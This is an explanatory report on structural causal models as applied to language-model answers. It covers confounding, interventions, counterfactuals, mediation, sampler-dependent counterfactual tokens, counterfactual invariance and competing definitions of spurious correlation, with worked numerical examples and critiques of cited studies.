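# Structural causal models and spurious correlations in language model answers

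## What a structural causal model is and what makes a correlation spurious

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of how a system produces the values people observe in it. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes, with noise terms for influences the model leaves out. Epidemiologists and economists use SCMs to work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system, which they can't determine from correlations alone. People who study language models use them to find out which features of a prompt affect the answer, and whether those features should. They worry about the many spurious correlations in training text. In the usual statistical sense, a correlation is spurious when two things vary together although neither affects the other.

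A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the prompt's tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities that sum to one. The program running the model draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. If the prompt is a film review followed by the question whether the review is positive or negative, an analyst can take the probabilities of the two answers, rescale them to sum to one, and try to explain the probability of "positive". For a fixed model and prompt, that probability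 is the same on every run, apart from rounding, because the only random step is drawing the tokens.

### Variables, equations and noise

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM by four ingredients. There are the endogenous variables, whose values the model accounts for, and the exogenous variables, or noise terms, whose values come from outside. There is one function for each endogenous variable:

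v ← f(pa, u)

where pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and u for its noise terms. The last ingredient is a probability distribution over the noise. Provided that no variable is directly or indirectly a cause of itself, fixing the noise fixes everything else.

A structural equation is written with an arrow because it is an assignment that runs one way only, from causes to effect. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the framework, illustrates this in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) with the equation y = βx + u, where x is a disease and y is a symptom. Anyone can rearrange it into x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom produced the disease. The causal graph records the direction with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because a missing arrow means there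 is no direct effect, while a drawn arrow allows for an effect of unknown size.

Take an invented set of film reviews. Half come from source A, where 90% of reviews are positive and 80% contain the word "festival". The other half come from source B, where the figures are 10% and 20%. Within each source, word and sentiment are independent. An SCM for these reviews has three equations, with noise terms making the random draws:

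- Source ← A or B, with probability 0.5 each
- Word ← present with probability 0.8 if Source is A, 0.2 if Source is B
- Sentiment ← positive with probability 0.9 if Source is A, 0.1 if Source is B

The graph has an arrow from Source to Word and another from Source to Sentiment. Nothing joins Word and Sentiment directly.

Source is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either causing the other. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* describes what happens when an analyst adjusts for a confounder, a mediator or a collider. Adjusting for a confounder, by comparing only cases that share its value, removes the misleading correlation. A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. For example, a reviewer's opinion affects their choice of adjectives, which affects a reader's impression of that opinion. Adjusting for a mediator hides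 the part of the effect that runs through it. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it creates a correlation where none existed. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently. Once a witness reports at least one tail, a head on one coin guarantees a tail on the other, so the results are no longer independent. An editor who kept only reviews that were positive or mentioned a festival would create a correlation in the same way, because every remaining review that didn't mention a festival would be positive.

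### Seeing a word and setting it

In a thousand of the invented reviews, 500 contain "festival". Of these, 400 come from A, and 360 of them are positive; 100 come from B, and 10 of them are positive. So P(positive | word) = 370/500 = 0.74. The 500 reviews without the word include 90 positive ones from A and 40 from B, so P(positive | no word) = 130/500 = 0.26, and the word therefore helps predict sentiment.

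Suppose somebody edits the reviews so that they all contain "festival". In an SCM this is an intervention, written do(Word = present). The analyst replaces the equation for Word with the constant "present" and leaves the other equations alone, so Source no longer influences Word. There are still 500 reviews from A, 450 of them positive, and 500 from B, 50 of them positive, so P(positive | do(Word = present)) = 0.50. Deleting the word from every review also gives 0.50.

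The gap between 0.74 and 0.50 comes entirely from the weights on the two sources. A person who finds the word in a review has learned that the review probably came from A: the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A person who puts the word there has learned nothing about where the review came from, and the weights stay at one half each. For a cause X, an outcome Y and a single confounder Z, Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the general formula:

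P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z

Ordinary conditioning would use P(z | x) in place of P(z). The formula lets an analyst use observational data to compute the result of an intervention without carrying it out. It holds only if Z is the only common cause. Pearl notes that when arrows join all three variables in the graph, the data cannot test this assumption, so the analyst has to rely on the graph being correct.

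### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association concerns P(y | x), what observing X implies about Y. Intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), what Y would be if somebody set X. Counterfactuals concern what Y would have been in a particular case if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still presents the same three levels. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse is not true. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all SCMs, in a precise measure-theoretic sense, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels, no matter how much of that data is available.

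Their worked example shows how much the levels can differ. A quarter of the patients in an imaginary population have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the others. Doctors tend to prescribe it for high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients have. Among those who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to raise the probability of survival by about 0.42. But if everyone had to take it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody could, so the drug actually lowers the probability of survival by 0.15.

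The counterfactual question concerns the untreated patients who died. Would they have lived with the drug? The procedure for answering has three steps.

1. Abduction: use what happened in the case to work out what its noise terms must have been. Untreated patients who died make up 48.3% of the population, and resistant ones among them 1.05%. A patient in this group is therefore resistant with probability 0.0105/0.483, about 0.022.
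2. Action: replace the equation for the treatment with the constant "treated".
3. Prediction: run the altered equations with the noise terms from the abduction step. With the drug, resistant patients live and the others die, so the answer is about 2.2%.

No experiment could have produced that figure, because no one can go back and treat people who have already died. The overall figure of 25% would have been badly wrong for this group.

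For the reviews the procedure is short. Take a positive review that contains "festival", keep its noise terms, delete the word and recompute. The equation for Sentiment does not contain Word, so the review stays positive, and the same goes for every other review in the set. This is a stronger result than the unchanged 0.50, since an average can stay put while half the cases go up and half go down. (The name for this stronger property is counterfactual invariance.)

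The three steps are mechanical when the SCM is complete. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026), in *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, observe that the steps require a known SCM and measurements without noise. In their simulations of chaotic systems, slight errors in the parameters could leave estimates of what did happen accurate while predictions of what would have happened were far off. An analyst who has a language model can rerun it on an altered prompt with the same random seed, and so compute a counterfactual about its output. The analyst can't do the same for the person who wrote the review, because nobody has access to a reviewer's noise terms.

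### Total, direct and indirect effects

The usual summary of an intervention is the average treatment effect (ATE), the mean change in the outcome when somebody sets X to one value rather than another:

ATE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

E stands for the average over all cases. The ATE of "festival" on sentiment is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, and the ATE of the drug on survival is −0.15.

Often the question is how an effect travels. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, takes hiring as an example. An applicant's sex may influence the decision through qualifications, or it may influence the decision with qualifications unchanged, and a court hearing a discrimination case cares about the latter. Write Y(x) for the value of Y when somebody sets X to x, Z(x) for the value that the mediator Z then takes, and Y(x, z) for the value of Y when somebody sets both. For a change of X from x₀ to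 x₁:

- Total effect: TE = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(x₁, Z(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(x₀, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀)]

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when X changes but the mediator keeps, in each case, the value it would have had without the change. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when X stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had if X had changed. Both effects combine two settings of X within one case, so they belong to the counterfactual level. Estimating them in human subjects requires extra assumptions because an experimenter cannot observe the same person both treated and untreated. An analyst can run a network once with each setting of X and combine the results, which is why mediation analysis has become a common way to study a network's internal parts.

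The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. The general rule is that the total effect equals the direct effect of the change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from x₁ back to x₀. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. Treatment cures this patient. If the patient gets the drug but aspirin stays at its untreated level, which is none, the drug does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. Assuming that aspirin alone is no cure, giving it without the drug does nothing either, so the indirect effect is also zero. The total effect is one, and all of it comes from the combination. Describing an effect as "60% direct and 40% indirect" therefore assumes that cause and mediator do not interact like this, and in a neural network they may well do so.

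### A classifier that has learned the word

Suppose a language model is trained on the invented reviews to give each one a score between 0 and 1 for "positive". Guessing from the word "festival" alone is right for 74% of these reviews, against 50% for a coin toss. Training favours whatever reduces error on the data, and the word does so at least where the rest of the wording leaves the verdict unclear. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, draw an SCM of the same kind for sentiment analysis. Their example is "Nolan", a name that appears mostly in positive reviews because a hidden bias in the collection influences both the context words and the label. They argue that ordinary training learns indiscriminately from the path through this bias and from the sentiment words.

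To test whether the classifier depends on "festival", the analyst inserts the word into reviews that lack it, deletes it from those that contain it, and compares the mean scores. In this invented case, the mean is 0.42 without the word and 0.62 with it, so the average treatment effect (ATE) of the word on the score is 0.20.

To fill in the remaining figures, we assume that the word "festival" adds 0.20 to the score of any review. We also assume that the rest of the wording is independent of "festival" within each source, and that it raises the scores of A's reviews by 0.30 on average over B's. The answers to the two questions, about the reviews and about the classifier, are then as follows.

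| Quantity | Word present | Word absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews, as found | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Share of positive reviews, word set by hand | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mean classifier score, as found | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Mean classifier score, word set by hand | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Confounding distorts analysts' estimates of a model's behavior as well as the model's judgments of reviews. An analyst who only compared the scores of reviews with and without the word would estimate its influence at 0.38, almost twice the true figure. The extra 0.18 comes from the rest of the wording, which differs between the sources.

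The effect formulas also apply, with Source as the cause, Word as the mediator and the score as the outcome. Changing the source from B to A raises the mean score from 0.31 to 0.73, a total effect of 0.42. The indirect effect through "festival" is 0.12, because the word becomes 60 percentage points more common and adds 0.20 to the score when it appears. The direct effect is 0.30, which is direct only in the sense that it bypasses "festival"; it still passes through all the other words. The two effects sum to the total here because the word adds the same amount to every review's score.

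### Two senses of "spurious"

The word "festival" has no effect on whether a review is positive, but it has an effect of 0.20 on the classifier's score. Training the classifier adds an arrow from Word to Score but none from Word to Sentiment. "Spurious" describes a feature's relation to the task, so a spurious feature can still be a cause of the model's answer. All causal analysis of model answers depends on this distinction. An experiment on the model can show that the word changes the score, but not whether it should, which depends on the task. A spurious correlation in the training data also doesn't prove that the model relies on it, because the model may have learned to use other features that predict the label better.

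The literature does not always distinguish a non-causal correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, calls a correlated, non-causal feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. That convention is workable for a benchmark, but it leaves no name for a misleading feature in the data before anyone has tested a model.

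*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes between two kinds of features that researchers have called spurious. In the paper's causal graph for text classification, the film title "Titanic" correlates with positive labels only through a common cause, so a model is non-robust if swapping the title changes its prediction. The word "not" also correlates with certain labels in the datasets, but it affects the meaning of the text. The paper separates the two cases with two counterfactual probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example that has it would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks both the feature and a given label would produce that label. "Titanic" is low on both. "Not" often has a high probability of necessity,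 because removing it reverses the meaning, and a low probability of sufficiency, because its presence alone doesn't determine the label.

Joshi and colleagues then define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. That makes "not" spurious as well, and they admit that on a strict reading the definition would make arguably every feature in language spurious. This is awkward for judging a model, since a classifier that ignored "not" would be worse. It seems better to say that "not" is relevant to the task, that a model should use it, and that the mistake is using it without considering the words around it.

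Most researchers don't use a causal definition of spurious correlation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12 of them, about 4%. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it fails to generalise to new data (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), social or ethical harm (28%) and unlikeness to what a human would use (18%); some papers gave several reasons. These criteria can conflict with the statistical one. Bell and Wang give the example of the correlation between the tides and the brightness of the night, which is spurious in the statistical sense because the moon's phase drives both. The correlation is still reliable enough to help someone predict the tide from the night sky.

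So a non-causal correlation need not be fragile. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy model similar to the festival reviews to give a reason to expect fragility anyway. In the model, pizza reviews tend to be positive and sushi reviews negative, and a parameter α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of the link. The festival figures correspond to α = 0.48. It is much easier to imagine other reviewers for whom α has the opposite sign than reviewers who use "delicious" to complain. If the two sources swapped their habits of using the word "festival", the rule that was right for 74% of the reviews would be right for 26%.

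Eisenstein's toy model also rules out others' proposal to count every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. Suppose that writers use "was" and "wasn't" equally often, whatever their opinion. Then "delicious" appears as often in negative reviews ("wasn't delicious") as in positive ones, so on its own it has no correlation with the label. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" always reverses the verdict. Whether a word correlates with the label therefore doesn't show whether the word matters. Pearl had already listed spurious correlation, along with confounding and intervention, among the concepts that nobody can define from the distribution of the data alone. Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition is possible without knowledge of the task. For the reviews, somebody who knows how people write about films has to decide whether an arrow belongs between "festival"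 and the verdict.

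## Choosing the variables, drawing the graph and marking the spurious paths

To explain a language model's answer, an analyst first has to choose the variables for the graph. Each should be something that could change while the others stay the same. In a film review, for example, the writer could mention a festival or leave it out without changing their opinion of the film, and the opinion could change without affecting the mention. Word count and character count don't work well together as variables, because nobody can freely change one without changing the other. The graph should also include causes that nobody recorded. If the analyst of the festival reviews had left out the reviews' source, only a direct arrow could have explained the correlation between mentioning a festival and sentiment.

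### Four graphs and what their arrows mean

Researchers use several graphs for language models, and the same arrow means different things in each. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes three of the four graphs below. This report adds the fourth, the graph of written reasoning.

| Graph | What an arrow means | What the system's design guarantees | What the analyst assumes or has to test |
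|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts → text → prediction | A different concept would have led to a different text, and a different text to a different prediction | The model receives only the text | How the concepts affect each other and the text |
| Text → concepts the model perceives → prediction | A different reading of a concept would have led to a different prediction | The text comes first and the prediction last | Which concepts the model uses, how they are connected, and whether anything bypasses them |
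| Instruction → reasoning → answer | Different reasoning would have led to a different answer | Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones | Whether the answer depends on the reasoning, directly on the instruction, or on both |
| Parts of the network | A different activation in one part would have changed another part or the answer | The wiring limits which parts can affect which | Which parts matter for this answer, and what they stand for |

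The first graph is partly about the world. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses it for synthetic texts such as job applications, where an applicant's gender affects the quality label only through variables such as education and work experience. With real applications, an analyst would have to take those arrows from experts or earlier studies, because many different graphs can produce the same correlations. The step from text to prediction is easier to justify, because a writer's gender can reach the prediction only through the words, and an analyst can change the words and run the model again.

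The second graph needs the most evidence because nobody knows in advance which concepts a model uses, or whether it uses anything that people would recognise as a concept. In the last two graphs, the possible arrows are known from the start, and analysts can edit the reasoning or replace activations to test which ones carry an effect.

### How random sampling enters the graph

The graph needs a noise term for every token when the outcome is text that the model writes, but none when the outcome is an answer probability. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) draw a graph for generated text in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, in which each token depends on its probabilities and its own noise term.

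The equation for the token uses a method known as the Gumbel-max trick. For every token t in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number u(t) from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. It then picks a winner:

token ← the t with the largest value of log p(t) + u(t)

Each token is chosen with exactly its probability p(t), as in ordinary sampling, but an analyst can also keep the noise, change the text and see which token would have been chosen. If the rerun starts partway through a text, reusing the initial random seed would match the draws to different tokens, so Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every step. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, instead infer noise values that fit an observed text. Their graph also includes the network's internal representations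 and parameters, so they can ask how a particular sentence would have read if the network had been different.

Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program draws B. A change to the prompt would have made the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Both papers point out that the token the program would have drawn then depends on the choice of sampler.

- One sampler lays the tokens along a line from 0 to 1 in the order A, B, C and picks a random point. B originally covered the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8. C now covers everything above 0.5, so the answer is C.
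- The same sampler with the order B, A, C gives B the stretch from 0 to 0.3 both times, so the answer is B.
- The Gumbel-max sampler gives B with probability 10/13, about 0.77, and otherwise C.

All three samplers produce the same token frequencies before and after the change, so no experiment on those frequencies could show which counterfactual is right. Chatzi and colleagues chose the Gumbel version partly because it is stable, meaning that it switches to another token only if that token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that, as a side effect, the method always raises the probability of the token originally drawn. In the example, B's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.77. Some of the resemblance between a counterfactual text and the original may therefore come from the sampler.

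An analyst can avoid the problem by using answer probabilities as the outcome, or by having the program always take the most probable token, as Toker and colleagues do. The problem is harder to avoid when studying a long text that the model normally writes with random draws.

### Letting the model fill in the equations

In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024), the analyst draws the graph and a language model supplies the equations. Each variable in this sequence-driven SCM has a list of possible sentences. A program works through the variables from causes to effects, giving the model only the sentences already chosen for each variable's parents. It then computes the probability of every sentence on the variable's list, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, and draws a sentence.

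The toy example has sentences about the weather, about going to the gym or for a run outside, and about whether the speaker's marathon time will improve. In one graph, the weather affects both the exercise and the marathon time. In the other, the exercise and the marathon time both affect the weather, which is absurd but makes the weather a collider. The small model GPT-2 generated 1,000 cases from each graph. As expected, adjusting for the weather weakened the correlation between exercise and marathon time in the first set and strengthened it in the second. The data follow the graph because the program shows GPT-2 only the text of a variable's parents when generating its sentence, so the result is not evidence that GPT-2 would connect the same sentences this way in an ordinary prompt.

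Bynum and Cho note that the model's training data are also a common ancestor of the variables. For a fixed model, the training data are the same in every case, so they can't make the variables vary together within a dataset. But they do affect the equations, so two models can give different answers on the same graph. In a 14-variable graph about breast cancer, Bynum and Cho changed a tumour's level of the protein PD-L1 from low to high, using 50 versions with different phrasings. On average, this didn't change the probability GPT-2 gave to one particular drug plan, but it always raised the probability Llama-3-8b gave. In one of the Llama datasets, raising PD-L1 increased the outcome even though higher PD-L1 levels were associated with lower outcome values, so an auditor who only compared cases would have got the sign of the effect wrong.

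Bynum and Cho's counterfactuals are looser than the ones defined earlier, because the program keeps every sentence that is not downstream of the change but redraws the downstream ones with fresh randomness. A difference between two drawn sentences could therefore be due to chance. In the breast cancer data, the therapy is the only variable downstream of PD-L1, and they mostly use its log-probability as the outcome, which removes this randomness.

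### Marking the spurious paths

After drawing the graph, the analyst finds every path between a feature and the correct label, whichever way the arrows point. A path transmits correlation unless it contains a collider or the analyst has adjusted for a non-collider between its ends. Adjusting for a collider opens the path through it.

1. Write down how the dataset came about: who wrote the texts, who supplied the labels, and which cases the collectors kept.
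2. List the open paths between the feature and the label.
3. Mark as spurious the paths that run through a common cause or exist only because of the way the collectors selected cases.
4. Look at the remaining paths, on which one variable affects the other, and decide whether the task permits a model to use them.

In the festival reviews the only path is Word ← Source → Sentiment, which is spurious. Selection can also create a spurious correlation, but it is easier to overlook because the data contain no variable for it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a collection restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will correlate with high ratings in the collection even if it doesn't among films in general.

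The fourth step requires judgment. If gender affects qualifications and qualifications affect hiring, the path from gender to hiring is causal, but an employer may still be forbidden to use parts of it. When the label causes the text, as when a disease causes the symptoms in a patient's report, the better test is whether a different label would have changed the feature. Asking only whether changing the feature would change the true label would wrongly rule out useful evidence. Deleting a headache from the report doesn't cure the migraine, yet a model should use the headache as evidence.

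A single feature can also have paths of both kinds. Joshi and colleagues give the example of natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "not" affects the right answer, but it is also more common in contradictions because the workers who wrote the examples often negated the first sentence to produce one. Deleting "not" and checking whether the prediction changes can't separate the two paths, because a perfect model's prediction would change too.

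The alternative is to keep the feature and vary the rest, but that brings in new features. Joshi and colleagues show this with word overlap between the two sentences, another feature that is relevant to the answer but does not determine it. They tested RoBERTa-large, a language model trained for the task, on pairs with high overlap in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. The model was right on 93.6% of these pairs when they came from the dataset it had learned from, and on 56.2% when they came from a purpose-built challenge set. The challenge set also required grammar that was rare in training, such as the passive voice, so some of the gap may not be due to reliance on overlap.

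### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of the label

For a feature whose paths are all spurious, the ideal is a model that ignores it. Veitch and colleagues define this precisely. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, X the text, and X(z) the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

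apart from cases of probability zero. This means that f may use only the part of the text that Z does not affect. Nobody can check the equation on ordinary data, which contain one version of each text. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a consequence of it that is visible in ordinary data, and they find that it depends on the direction of the arrow between text and label.

When the label causes the text, as when a reviewer forms an opinion and then writes, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of Z among cases with the same label. In the festival reviews, a perfect predictor that ignores the word "festival" still labels as positive 74% of the reviews that contain it and 26% of those that don't, because those are the true shares. Requiring its output to be independent of the word across all reviews would therefore penalize correct predictions. Among the positive reviews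 alone, its output is the same with or without the word.

When the text causes the label, the condition can be the opposite. Veitch and colleagues use the example of predicting whether readers will mark a product review as helpful, with the review's sentiment as Z. Readers vote after reading, so the text comes first. Suppose half the reviews are of books and half are of clothes. Of the book reviews, 80% are positive, compared with 20% of the clothing reviews. For each product, half the positive reviews and half the negative ones are detailed. Readers mark every book review as helpful, but only the detailed clothing reviews. A predictor that uses only the level of detail is invariant to sentiment, and its output is independent of sentiment across all reviews. Its output is not independent of sentiment among the helpful reviews, where 56% of the positive reviews are detailed, compared with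 83% of the negative ones. This is because negative reviews are more likely to be of clothes, and clothing reviews are marked as helpful only if they are detailed.

The graph explains the reversal. In the helpfulness example, the path from detail to sentiment is Detail → Votes ← Product → Sentiment. Votes are a collider, so this path is closed unless we compare cases with the same votes. When the label causes the text, the path from the useful words to Z is Words ← Label ← Source → Z, which is open unless we hold the label fixed.

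Veitch and colleagues also show that the within-label condition applies when the text causes the label and the label is linked to Z only through selection, that is, through which cases the collectors kept. This result requires the association to be purely spurious. They point out that fairness researchers have other names for both conditions. If Z is a protected attribute such as sex, independence across all cases is demographic parity, and independence within each label is equalized odds. In their analysis, the causal structure determines which of the two follows from treating people the same whatever their sex.

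The experiments used BERT, trained on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one dataset the label was the reviewer's rating, so the label caused the text. Common words such as "the" were altered to carry a meaningless signal that correlated with the rating, and the signal was then flipped to see how often the predicted label changed. With the penalty that matched this causal direction, it changed in 1.4% of reviews. The best result with the mismatched penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty also reduced accuracy. In a second test the label was whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, and positive and negative adjectives were swapped. Here the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap than training with no penalty did.

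A predictor can meet the right condition without being invariant, because the condition concerns distributions, and individual predictions could move in opposite directions and cancel out. The condition can also hold by accident if the graph lacks a common cause. Requiring invariance may also be too strict. An enthusiastic reviewer, for example, may write a longer and therefore more helpful review. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment can't use the part of length that is due to enthusiasm, although that information would be useful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance is the best protection against the worst shift in the data only under extra conditions, including that the association is purely spurious.

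The direction of the arrow between text and label is often unclear as well. It runs from label to text if the writer had the label in mind, and from text to label if an annotator read the text and then chose a label. Eisenstein remarks that many tasks fit either description. For film reviews, the analyst can at least find out whether the labels are the reviewers' own star ratings or were assigned by hired readers.

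### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define spurious correlations without a graph. They argue that in language understanding no single feature should carry information about the label. With two labels, each should have probability 0.5 given any one word, and they count any departure from this as spurious. For example, most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but a competent reader knows about negation and sarcasm and would not judge a review by that word alone.

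They explain such correlations with a simple model of how people build datasets. A person draws an example from a balanced source. If it combines a certain word with the "wrong" label, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with the favoured label becomes 1/(2 − r). A discard rate of 0.65 would produce the 0.74 found for "festival". Collecting more data in the same way does not change this share.

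The model leads to a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those examples have a given label, the analyst computes

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected without bias. With p₀ = 0.5, a share of 0.74 in 500 occurrences gives z = 10.7, and the same share in 10 occurrences gives 1.5. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to the roughly 28,000 words of SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, with a correction for testing so many words at once. They found a very large number of violations. Trained models had picked up some of them. When the authors gave a model single words with nothing else, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with high z than for those with low z. On a second dataset the difference was only 2 points. A lone word is a strange input for this task, so the result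 shows a learned association but not how much it matters in full sentences.

With enough data, almost every word will fail the test. At the threshold for 28,000 words, which is a z of about 5, a word with a share of 0.51 counts as biased once it has occurred 62,500 times. In a task about which word a phrase attaches to, Gardner and colleagues excuse some strong correlations because grammar nearly determines the answer, as when "of" follows "have".

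Eisenstein's toy grammar shows how demanding the criterion is. Let β₊ be the share of positive reviews that use "was" with a word of praise (the rest say something like "wasn't disappointing"), and let β₋ be the share of negative reviews that use "was" with a word of criticism (the rest say something like "wasn't delicious"). Then "was" carries no information about the verdict only if β₊ = β₋, and "delicious" carries none only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only if each share is one half, which would require reviewers to negate their adjectives half the time, and real reviewers don't. If both shares are a more natural 0.9, "delicious" correlates strongly with praise, and nobody would call that annotator bias. A larger grammar adds more conditions, so datasets that satisfy all of them would be extremely rare.

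As the earlier examples of pizza and "delicious" showed, the single-word criterion and the causal one can conflict in either direction. Eisenstein suggests concentrating on words that fail both tests because they correlate with the label but, under a plausible causal model, changing them would not change the label. That seems the most useful way to combine the two criteria. Word counts produce a long list of candidates with little effort, and the graph helps rule out the words that do affect the label.

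Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on the word "amazing" is useful for labelling film reviews accurately. They object to it in a test of whether a machine understands language, where it is reasonable to want a dataset that can't be solved from single words. But their definition does not tell an analyst which of a working model's dependences to worry about.

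### Graphs learned from the model's own answers

All of this assumes that someone can draw the graph. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues try to automatically learn a graph of how a model gets from text to answer. They applied their four-phase procedure to three models, including Google's Gemini-2-Flash.

1. **Labels.** The model classifies every text, and its predictions replace the correct labels, since the aim is to explain the model.
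2. **Concepts.** The model reads small batches of texts and proposes concepts that separate the classes. It then records, for each text, which classes each concept supports. In a patient's report, a headache might support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza. The procedure drops concepts that are usually absent or usually support every class.
3. **Counterfactuals.** The model rewrites each text in a chain of 11 rounds, trying in each round to change one concept after another. It labels the new text itself. A rewrite survives only if the intended concept moved as requested and no more than one or two others changed. After a failure the model gets up to five more attempts.
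4. **Graph.** An algorithm called σ-CG infers arrows from the statistical dependences in the expanded data. It allows loops between concepts. The researchers require that the text has only outgoing arrows, that the prediction has only incoming ones, and that the text affects the prediction only through the concepts.

For disease diagnosis, Gemini-2-Flash produced the concepts fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity. These match symptoms that had been built into the synthetic texts, which is a good sign for the second phase. The three models produced different lists for real film reviews, which have no built-in concepts to check against.

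Nobody knows the true graph, so the researchers tested whether the parents of a concept or prediction in their graph predict it well. They trained a simple statistical classifier to guess Gemini-2-Flash's diagnosis from the parent concepts alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 33% by chance and an average of 61% for classifiers that used other sets of concepts. The parents did better than the average of the other sets for every model and task, by 2 to 8 percentage points when the target was the model's prediction.

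The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the other sets were all those that lacked at least one parent, including sets with a single concept. If all four of Gemini's concepts had been parents, the competing sets would have contained two concepts on average, and using more of the relevant information would have been enough for the parents to win. The researchers also report that the parents always ranked among the three best sets for Gemini's diagnoses, and half the time for those of the model Qwen3-14B.

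A bigger problem is that predictive accuracy measures only association. "Festival" predicts a review's sentiment 74% of the time without affecting it. Any method that picks the concepts most strongly correlated with the output would tend to pass this test, whether or not it got the arrows right. The test can't check the direction of arrows between concepts and the prediction at all, because the researchers fixed it in advance by making every concept that the algorithm connects to the prediction a parent of the prediction.

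The 67% figure also makes it unclear whether the third requirement in the last phase is met. If the text affects the diagnosis only through the concepts, the concepts should account for nearly all of the diagnoses, but the classifier missed a third of them. The classifier may have been too simple, the concept labels may have been noisy, or Gemini may also use things that are not on the list.

The same model names the concepts, labels the texts, writes the counterfactuals and decides which to keep. The researchers acknowledge that its errors could spread from one step to the next. If the model wrongly treats light sensitivity as evidence of migraine, it will label the texts accordingly and accept counterfactuals that fit the mistake. The concept labels are also partly opinions about the answer. Labelling a symptom as supporting migraine is already a judgment about the diagnosis, so a correlation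 between the two is unsurprising. Because the labelling is a separate task with its own prompt, it doesn't show that the model uses those concepts when someone asks only for a diagnosis.

The filter in the third phase may add correlations, because it keeps only rewrites in which few other concepts changed, and selecting data this way can make previously unconnected variables correlated. As the data grew, the arrows in the graphs for Gemini and Qwen eventually stopped changing, while a few in the graph for gpt-OSS-20b kept changing. Stability shows that more rewriting would not alter the result, but a biased procedure can also produce stable graphs.

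For each parent concept, a causal test would instead compare the model's diagnosis before and after a rewrite that changed only that concept. The analyst would do the same for each concept without an arrow to the diagnosis, holding the parents fixed, and the diagnosis should not change. People or a different model would have to confirm that the rewrites made the intended changes.

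## Changing one concept in the text and measuring the effect on the answer

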